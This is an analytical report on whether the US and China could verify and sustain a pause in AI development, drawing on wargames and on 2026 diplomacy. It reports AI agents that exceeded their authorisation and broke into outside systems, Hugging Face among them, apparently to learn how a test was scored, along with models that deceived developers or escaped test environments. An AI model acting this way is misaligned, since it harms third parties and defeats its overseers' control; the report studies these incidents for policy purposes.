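The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose China thinks there is a 5 percent chance that racing to build the kind of AI it and the United States are developing would end in a loss of control. If this danger is real, the United States reports it 90 percent of the time. If it is not, the United States still reports it 50 percent of the time, either to slow China down or because it has mistaken a flaw in one company's AI for a general one.

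In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 50, and those would produce 45 true reports. The other 950 would produce 475 false reports. Of the 520 reports, 45 would be true, so after hearing one, China should put the probability that the danger is real at about 8.7 percent. That is just below the threshold of 1/11, or about 9.1 percent, in the earlier payoff table, so China should keep racing even if it is certain that the United States has stopped.

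Suppose Chinese inspectors can examine the evidence, and this cuts false reports to 5 percent of harmless situations. The 950 harmless situations would then produce only 47.5 false reports on average, and the same American report would raise China's estimate to about 49 percent.

| What China can check | False reports | China's estimate after a report | How sure China must be that the US will pause |
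|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 8.7% | No level of confidence is enough |
| That the US is not bluffing | 30% | 14% | 63% |
| That the fault is also not confined to one company | 5% | 49% | 11% |

The middle row shows why honesty alone might not be enough. Inspectors could confirm that the American model had deceived its developers without learning whether a Chinese model would do the same.

The result also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. A Chinese official who first gave the claim a 1 percent chance of being true would raise that to only about 15 percent after a report that inspectors had checked. Two governments with different prior beliefs could therefore see the same evidence and still disagree about whether to stop.

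### What a government could show

Washington would want to convince Beijing while giving away as little as possible. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four ways in which working with a rival on safety could backfire. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid. The rival might also use its access to do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and writing shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations of AI systems.

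**Incident notices** would give away the least, because a government can tell a rival that a system escaped or deceived its developers without explaining how it was built. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be before they report it, and who should be told what. Such an agreement would help with the conflicting definitions of loss of control described earlier. But notices are easy to fake, and a government that sent its first one in the middle of a close race would invite suspicion. It might be more credible if it had already reported a dozen minor incidents when reporting them brought no advantage.

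On **test methods**, the Foreign Affairs article recommends that the two countries discuss how to organise red teams, which are groups that try to break an AI system's safety controls, but keep their tactics to themselves. A tactic for testing a model can also improve it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved performance on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some models.

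Sharing a good test method might persuade Beijing more than sharing a test result, because Chinese scientists could run the test on Chinese models. They would not have to trust Washington, and they would learn whether the fault was confined to one American company's models. Chinese laboratories already do some work of this kind. In July 2025, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 models and found warning signs that several would engage in strategic deception.

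Sharing methods only works if the recipients can use them. The same article attributes the failure of the first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, partly to a mismatch of expertise. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent diplomats more concerned with foreign policy and American controls on chips.

**Test results** reveal more because they describe a particular system and may show how capable it is. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that rivals exchange updates on their internal AI capabilities, along with the locations of their major data centres. This would help each judge whether the other was close to building something catastrophically dangerous. But the sender can choose which results to share, and the recipient may not be able to tell whether they came from the model in question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI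 Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of evaluations as a separate verification problem.

Supervised access would deal with some of these doubts. Chinese scientists could run their own tests on the American model, on American machines and with American staff watching. The American and British AI safety institutes have tested models jointly, but their governments are allies. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing can require privileged access to both the model and the testing system, and a hostile visitor might tamper with either. A deceptive model might also behave well during the visitors' tests, and they would then conclude that the Americans had made up the evidence.

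**Model weights** would let Chinese scientists repeat every test on their own copy. But sharing them would also give China the system itself, and with it much of the American lead, and would create a second copy of a model that might be trying to escape. The Foreign Affairs article would rule out any cooperation that needs access to a model's inner workings. For weights, Bucknall and colleagues propose only common standards for protecting them, with outsiders checking the protection without seeing the weights.

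In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. As Bucknall and colleagues note, the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. The Soviet Union also did not have to trust an American claim about a hidden danger, because both sides already knew what a stolen warhead could do.

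Even full access to an AI system might not settle a dispute about it. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 could distinguish types of missile by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and experts on both sides could validate the measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens. Methods for studying what goes on inside these systems do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. American and Chinese scientists could therefore examine the same model and come to different conclusions in good faith.

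### Checking that the other side has stopped

Even if Beijing believed the warning, China and the United States would each still need to know whether the other had paused. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say inspectors must check both that each country is using its declared computing power as it claims and that it has no large undeclared supply. Most proposals focus on AI chips because, unlike algorithms and data, chips are physical objects that people can count.

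Counting the chips would start at the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the rules in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which chip factories, their customers and the data centres holding the chips would register with the government and submit to inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell chips. Many ordinary goods are regulated in a similar way, but one government's register is not proof to another, which would want to check it independently.

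Inspectors could begin work in data centres almost at once if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests they count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none are removed. Chips that could prove their location remotely would make some inspections unnecessary, but that requires new technology.

Undeclared data centres are harder to check. Satellite images can help, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of verification methods, estimates that others could detect a facility with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That estimate rests on a single analysis, which does not establish the smallest facility that could be detected. Researchers have also done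 little work on detecting facilities that a state actively tries to hide.

The hardest task is checking what known chips are doing. During a pause, companies would presumably keep serving existing models to customers, so data centres would still be busy, and inspectors would have to tell this ordinary use from the training of a new model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which neither side has to trust chips made by the other. Devices on the network record the data centre's traffic, the operator commits to these records in advance, and inspectors check a random sample of them on isolated computers.

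Inspectors can catch large violations by checking a small random sample of records. If they check one record in every 1,000, a country with 1,000 forbidden records has about a 37 percent chance of escaping detection (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and a country with 5,000 has less than a 1 percent chance. But sampling works only if the devices record all the traffic and inspectors can recognise training in the records.

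Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around the methods that rely on chips or attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready, because governments could protect whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence agencies without new technology. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

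*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates which kinds of agreement states could verify now and which only after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
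| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause in training belongs in the fourth row. If these estimates are right, two governments that received shocking evidence tomorrow could share what they knew about it, but neither could reliably verify that the other had stopped training.

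The AI Futures Project describes running into this problem in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The team was writing a story and wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could program better than any human. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist. So they added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the plot, named after the American crash programme for Covid vaccines. Their tabletop exercise begins much too late for a five-year effort of this kind.

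### How long a verified pause could last

Even a pause that both sides can verify may become harder to maintain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Both stop advancing their AI but keep adding chips. A country that cheats in the second year has more computing power than one that cheats in the first, so it needs less time to reach the level at which the frontier was frozen.

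In Gan's example, the lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause. After two years, it would need less than 6. The leader therefore has to discover cheating sooner to respond in time, which requires more intensive and more expensive monitoring. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. Joint progress on safety research makes cooperation more valuable, which extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5.

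The pause in Plan A is supposed to last five years, longer than any of these. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, so the exact number of months matters little, but the mechanism seems sound. An agreement that also limited the number of new chips would presumably last longer, since the mechanism depends on computing power growing during the pause.

### Whether arms control suits AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that better equipment would solve the problem. In their contribution to Kreps and colleagues' collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, so to learn its purpose an inspector has to look closely at algorithms, training data and how the state uses them. That inspection could reveal military weaknesses and industrial secrets. They think a state would rather keep competing than accept such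 inspections, even if both sides would benefit from restraint.

They therefore reject the popular idea of an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns very little about a country's conventional forces, but AI is used throughout the economy and much of the military, so someone inspecting AI might learn about almost everything.

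Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies would agree to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example by running it on separate hardware or watermarking it. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts and profitable markets. The cartel could make an arms race easier to monitor, but it would do little about loss of control, because a civilian research model could also escape.

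Harack and colleagues accept part of this argument. They call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements, and they are pessimistic about regulating AI in weapons. But a pause could limit training for civilian and military systems alike, so inspectors would mainly need to know how much computing went into a system. Harack and colleagues think states could check computations without reading the secrets in them. States would need to install special equipment in data centres and build a neutral data centre, inspected by both sides, where tests could run in private.

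That answers the objection in principle, but Vaynman and Volpe describe the present more accurately, because states do not yet have the equipment. Some of it would also create risks. Bucknall and colleagues point out that inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, and that a rival helping to design the verification system might hide a flaw in it so that it could cheat. They suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people to find flaws. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that legal and commercial obstacles may stop an agreement before technical ones do, and it leaves open what a state should do after it catches a violation.

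Baker and colleagues think that a near-disaster, or experimental results that clearly showed a severe threat, might change the politics quickly. They cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. But engineers would still need time to build the missing equipment, so for the first months or years governments would have to rely on chip counts, cameras, interviews and spies. In the invented example, those methods might be enough if China put the danger at 49 percent, because it would then need only an 11 percent chance that the United States would pause, but it would need much better proof if it put the danger at 14 percent.

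## What Washington and Beijing did after the AI incidents of 2026

Baker and colleagues thought a near-disaster might change the politics of AI quickly. The incidents of 2026 were less serious than that, but unlike those in crisis exercises, they were real. AI agents belonging to American companies broke into outside computer systems without authorisation, and the American and Chinese presidents met in Washington about ten weeks after the worst case. No facilitator or game rules shaped the governments' responses. But trade disputes, an election and earlier diplomacy also influenced them, so it is unclear how much the incidents themselves mattered.

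### Break-ins by AI agents

The worst case was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It happened between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Attributing the attack therefore took about a week, roughly the time between the two turns of Robot Insurgency.

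METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI had not intended that, so the agents were misaligned, though their aim was much less sinister than that of the AI in *AI 2027*.

Other cases followed. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it described as misconfigured (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

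These incidents were probably losses of control under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, but not under the Singapore Consensus, because the companies regained control. Beijing could also find Anthropic's account reassuring, by concluding that American engineers had set up their tests carelessly and that Chinese laboratories need only be more careful.

Beijing had little reason to suspect an American bluff, because OpenAI admitted the break-in even though this hurt its reputation somewhat, and METR published its findings. But in the previous section's invented example, ruling out a bluff raised China's estimate of the danger from 5 percent to only 14 percent. China would still have needed to be 63 percent sure that the United States would pause, and the American president was saying that it would not.

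### What the companies gave up

For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had also delayed its largest planned run of trial-and-error training until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity tests.

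By 25 September, after further incidents, OpenAI had paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had better safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

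The companies gave something up by making these decisions, and OpenAI did not wait for a Chinese competitor to do the same. No team in Intelligence Rising delayed deployment over an imminent danger. But those teams were about to deploy the technology that would end the race, whereas OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September and was holding back its successor. A company whose agents break into other people's systems also risks lawsuits and lost customers, so it has reasons for caution that a government might not share.

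The first pause was also small compared with the American lead. If that lead was six months, as in Gan's example, stopping all American development for two weeks would have used up about 8 percent of it, and OpenAI stopped only one kind of its own training.

Some people inside the industry wanted much more. NDTV reported in September 2026 that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned before his shares vested, warning that AI could kill all humans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

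Both executives said they wanted the industry to slow down, but the only promise they made on the spot would not by itself make them lose their place in the race. That was reasonable in a stag hunt like this one, where each company was willing to slow down if the others did but could not be sure they would.

### The September announcement

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Some weeks earlier, Trump had asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the US would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Before the summit, he said that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China took the same position.

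The White House published its account of the summit on 25 September. According to the account, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and would hold the next exchange by November. They had also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents.

China's version followed a day later. Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight points of consensus, and the seventh contains the same two agreements. The English texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together, differ mainly on the date of the next exchange, which Washington promises "by" November and Beijing "in" November.

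The governments also described the technology differently. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using "AI".

Neither government announced a pause, an exchange of evidence about particular AI systems, or inspections. The day after the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. He was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Vance had made much the same argument a year earlier in answer to a hypothetical question, but Trump was speaking after American AI agents had escaped their tests.

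The incident channel resembles the back channel that players in Robot Insurgency wanted. The incident channel's most obvious use is to keep either government from mistaking an AI incident for a deliberate attack by the other. In a passage from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking.

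A channel would let them say so, but the other side might not believe it, as in Cyber Surprise. The September texts also do not define "incident". The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would staff the channel on each side. By mid-November the leaders were still trying to turn the idea into a working arrangement.

### What changed in November

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a speech before the meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. With shared test methods, Chinese scientists might learn whether their own models would behave as OpenAI's did in July.

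After the meeting, Trump seemed to reverse his position. He told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

Bessent described a more specific understanding, that AI should not launch major military actions without a human involved. He also said competition would continue and that American laboratories had to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The understanding extends the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons to other forces. But it does not appear in any written statement from the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*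 reports. It also concerns how much authority commanders give to AI, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a company's test and had no such authority.

| Measure | Where it comes from | What each side would have to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' written statements | Officials' time |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written statements | Some secrecy, whenever they used it |
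| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's expectation before Shenzhen | Perhaps some technical knowledge |
| Humans involved in major military actions | Bessent's account of the talks | Some speed in war, if they complied |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters | Unknown, since he gave no details |

The most binding items in the table also require the least of the two countries. The evidence for the measures that might eventually limit either country is what one American official or the president said after the meeting. China's account is compatible with those statements but less definite. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control.

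The Shenzhen meeting took place within the November deadline, and the leaders discussed AI there. The formal dialogue was due to follow, and the two governments had confirmed that officials would hold the next round on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The article, from a Taiwanese news site, counts September talks between Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng as the first round. On 8 October, the Chinese foreign ministry had still declined to say when the new dialogue would first meet, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

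### How Chinese officials and researchers responded

Chinese officials mostly avoided commenting on particular American failures. On 25 July, less than two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the foreign ministry said China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two presidents had already agreed on AI (Li Pingshu 李平书, 2026, *外交部：中方愿同美方一道，在人工智能领域落实好两国元首重要共识*). In Washington, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

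Beijing may have had diplomatic reasons for this restraint, since it was preparing for a state visit. It may also have thought that its own companies could have similar incidents. China was behind in the race and so had some reason to demand that American companies stop, but it did not use the incidents to do so.

Chinese researchers could be more direct. Li Yan (李豔) directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading think tank in Beijing. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li treats the incidents as repeated warnings. Li mentions models that broke out of restricted test environments and others that faked identities or deceived people, and concludes that no country can contain such risks alone.

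Li also describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone moves faster as calls to slow down grow louder, because neither side will pause alone and each fears losing the initiative in computing, military AI and industrial standards. Vance has a similar worry on the American side. But the dilemma describes what happens without an agreement, and Li thinks the two countries could do something about it. He suggests a system for notifying each other of incidents, agreed red lines for high-risk behaviour, and a search for ways to control the pace of development together.

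The last suggestion goes further than anything in either government's statement. Li published it just after the summit, so the authorities probably found it acceptable, but a think-tank director can propose something without committing China to it.

The two governments also disagree about where to make AI rules. At the end of September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, as well as talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. In November the United States signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries, and China's foreign ministry responded by criticising closed and exclusive blocs, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). Two countries can run a hotline despite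 such a disagreement, but they would find it harder to agree on who inspects a pause.

### Trading chips for safety

In principle, the United States could relax its export controls on chips in exchange for China accepting limits or checks on its AI projects. Each would get something it wanted, so the deal might work even if China worried less about misalignment than the United States did.

China could keep any chips it had already received even if it later stopped complying with such a deal, so the United States would have to trust a promise after giving up its leverage. More chips would also help China catch up. In several of the formal models described earlier, a narrower lead makes the outcome worse, because a leader in a close race often can't be as cautious as one with a comfortable margin.

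But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported that officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. The Treasury was therefore leading the talks with China on AI risks while helping to write rules to slow Chinese AI.

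China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Li had already argued that a responsible country should not use core technology to apply pressure. This suggests that at least some people in Beijing would resent an offer of chips in return for safety as much as they resent the controls.

The United States may also now have less to offer. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If so, it would still want better American chips, but Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older ones and would accept selling it none. A bargain would require him to offer the newer chips he was determined to keep. Verification would also be harder if China made its own chips, because inspectors would have to count them without American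 sales records.

The new rule did not stop the AI talks. Xi met Trump on the day it took effect and asked for more coordination on safety. Both governments may value the dialogue enough to protect it from the chip dispute, or it may require so little of them that neither gains anything by cancelling it.

### What moved the two governments

The presidents decided to hold a dialogue two months before the incidents, so the incidents cannot have caused that decision. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* noted that Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements. The decision ended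 a two-year gap that followed the Geneva meeting.

Unofficial contacts had already laid some of the groundwork. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants, including the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, met in Dubai, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), an account from a research centre at Tsinghua University. Experts there worked through scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". In August 2026, Chinese officials and experts met American participants in Beijing for a semi-official dialogue whose agenda included AI cooperation, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). That meeting came after the Hugging Face attack, but it was the third in a series that began in 2023.

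The incident channel looks more like a response to the summer's events. The presidents announced it in September, and it deals with the kind of event that had just occurred. Officials in New York worked on early warnings of AI threats shortly before the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. But Fudan University had already described hopes for a formal communication mechanism on AI, which would help avoid accidental conflict, before the May visit. The incidents probably made the channel more urgent and easier to justify, but the governments might well have created something similar without them.

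The AI talks took place largely through trade channels. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during their economic consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and officials used the same channel to prepare the November round. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the National Security Council and the State Department had led the earlier AI dialogue for the United States. By 2026 the treasury secretary led the American side.

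Both presidents also wanted a successful summit. They were extending a tariff truce and arranging lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. The September meeting produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so a hotline was useful to announce. This would explain why they reached an AI agreement that required little of either side, but not why they chose incidents as its subject when they could have announced a scientific exchange.

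Fear of cyberattacks may have mattered more than fear of misalignment. Even in May, both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). In November, Bessent complained that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. A channel for reporting AI incidents would help against human hackers as well as runaway agents, so a government could want one without believing that AI might escape human control.

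Trump's change of tone between September and November is also hard to attribute to the July break-in, because he had known about it all along. In the meantime, growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and his party had lost ground in midterm elections in which voters from both parties objected to the unchecked building of data centres. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to The Straits Times that Trump had room to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead, though Chan still thought a grand bargain or an arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a large lead makes a state more willing to pause, but Trump approved talks while keeping the lead.

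RAND's exercises gave little reason to expect much more cooperation. Players wanted China's help once AI agents had spread through networks that the United States could not clean up alone. In July 2026, the agents belonged to OpenAI, which could contain them itself. The American government learned that AI agents could escape from a test and attack another company, but it did not need Beijing's help to stop them.

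## How far the design of the exercises explains their results

Teams in Intelligence Rising kept racing, while players in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help. The players in Robot Insurgency had much stronger evidence of danger, which might explain the difference, but the design of each exercise might also explain it.

### Who played and who ran the games

Recruiting players from AI-safety circles should make a game more cooperative, because they already believe that AI could escape control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* reports that at least one team championed safety in almost every game, perhaps because of the players' own views. Even so, no team delayed deployment, and less worried players would presumably have been even less inclined to wait.

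Role-play can also make the same recruits more likely to race. A safety researcher playing a technology executive has to rely on their own opinion of how executives behave, and may well think executives are reckless. When facilitators report that companies behaved less responsibly than governments, the result may partly reflect what the players thought of companies.

RAND mostly invited people with an interest in AI policy to Robot Insurgency. They are probably readier than an average cabinet to believe that an AI has gone rogue, which makes them more inclined to work with China against it.

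The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising also designed it, and they acknowledge "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They made AI advance faster than their own median forecasts so that players would come to expect faster progress. Real progress later turned out closer to the game than they had expected. They also designed the game so that companies would race ahead of any government that did not act early, which made it likely that governments would fall behind, as they did in most games.

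These are sensible choices for a teaching game, but Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that such a game may need a different design from a research game. She also warns that the people who decide the results of moves sometimes steer a game without acknowledging "their thumb on the scale". *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017) advises organisers not to let a game's sponsor or main stakeholders decide results, and to have an independent board review the design, play and analysis. Saeri's part in the Intelligence Rising study fell short of such a review because he worked from the facilitators' own records and memories.

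### How victory, time and stakes affect the choice

Victory conditions encourage racing because a player may care more about winning than about avoiding disaster. In an invented example, a team's AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe. Waiting a turn would raise this to 80 percent, but a rival has a 50 percent chance of deploying its own AI first. The team would win 50 percent of the time by deploying now and 40 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.8) by waiting, so a player who only wants to win should deploy now.

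The answer changes if the team uses the payoffs from the earlier example, in which winning is worth 1, a rival's win −1 and a loss of control −10. If the rival's AI would also have a 50 percent chance of being safe, deploying now is worth −4.5 and waiting −3.35, so the team should wait. A government that cared about survival would use something like these payoffs, but a player who treats every outcome except victory as a defeat has no reason to. The American player in the AI Safety Camp game recognised this only afterwards.

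Short exercises make cooperation harder in some ways and easier in others. Four hours is too short to build much trust, and players who know that the game is about to end have little reason to fear punishment for cheating. But a short game removes many obstacles to a treaty. In the AI Safety Camp game, five people agreed on one without having to persuade a legislature, an army or thousands of employees.

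The lack of real stakes also makes it easier for players both to gamble recklessly and to make generous concessions. Tecott argues that even a realistic game can't show that players behave as policymakers would if millions of lives were at stake. Players endanger no one when they deploy a dangerous AI in the exercise, and they don't have to justify to voters giving up half of America's lead.

### What made cooperation easier to recommend

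The authoritative briefing in the second turn of Robot Insurgency pushed players towards cooperation by leaving no doubt that the danger was real and that China was not responsible. A real president might receive conflicting assessments, with one agency blaming the AI and another blaming Beijing.

China's absence pushed the results in the same direction, since nobody could reject the players' proposals or demand something in return. Putting Westerners in the Chinese roles, as Intelligence Rising usually did, has a less predictable effect. Most of those players took safety seriously, but the one in the AI Safety Camp game set out to be ruthless. Tecott thinks it is hard to represent an adversary's thinking well enough to draw conclusions from it.

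RAND also had the players discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs presented. Smith and colleagues' summary of the scenario mentions a shutdown of digital systems and military options against states that might be responsible, but not a pause in AI development. People in a two-hour meeting may not get to an option that nobody has presented to them, which could help explain why no pause appears among the capabilities and plans the players asked for.

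In the AI Futures Project's paired games, the role briefs pushed the worried government directly towards cooperation, so the only result was whether it managed to cooperate.

Most of these features made racing more likely in Intelligence Rising and cooperation more likely in Robot Insurgency. The two exercises might therefore have ended differently from each other even if the players had seen the same evidence.

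### What the small numbers allow

No team delayed deployment in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, but if the games were independent, this result is compatible with a true rate of delay of up to about 7 percent of games (a one-sided 95 percent bound). If each game had a 7 percent chance of a delay, 43 games without one would happen slightly less than 5 percent of the time.

However, the games were not really independent, because the same three people ran them, compared notes and recruited players by word of mouth. Some games also did not reach deployment. Each of these problems means that the 43 games provide less evidence than 43 independent games would.

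| Independent chances to delay | Highest true rate compatible with no delays |
|---|---|
| 43 | 7% |
| 35 | 8% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 3 | 63% |

The last row would apply if a facilitator's style fully determined the result, so that all the games one facilitator ran counted as a single observation. That is surely too pessimistic, but nobody has published the data needed to tell which row is closest to the truth.

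In Robot Insurgency, participants in all four groups said that cooperation with China would be vital. If only 47 percent of such groups would say this, four out of four would still do so about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴), so the result is compatible with a rate that low. If overlapping invitations made the four groups equivalent to only two independent ones, the lowest compatible rate would be about 22 percent. The 50 participants can't be counted as independent either, because people in the same meeting influence one another. RAND also slightly changed the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so the runs were not exact repetitions.

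The AI Futures Project's two games with a worried government provide even weaker evidence. A single game that ends in a pause is compatible with a true pause rate as low as 5 percent, and a single game that ends without one is compatible with a rate as high as 95 percent.

The two larger results do not show that proof of a loss of control raises cooperation from under 7 percent to over 47 percent, because they measure different things. A team that delayed deployment in Intelligence Rising would have risked losing the game, whereas a player who called cooperation vital in Robot Insurgency gave up nothing. The same person could consistently refuse to delay in the first exercise and recommend a call to Beijing in the second. More runs of both exercises would make each figure more precise, but would not make them comparable.

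### Using the players' reasons

*The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2019) treats war gaming as a distinct way of gaining knowledge, with its own rules for telling truth from error. One such rule might be to rely more on the reasons players give than on how often they take a given action.

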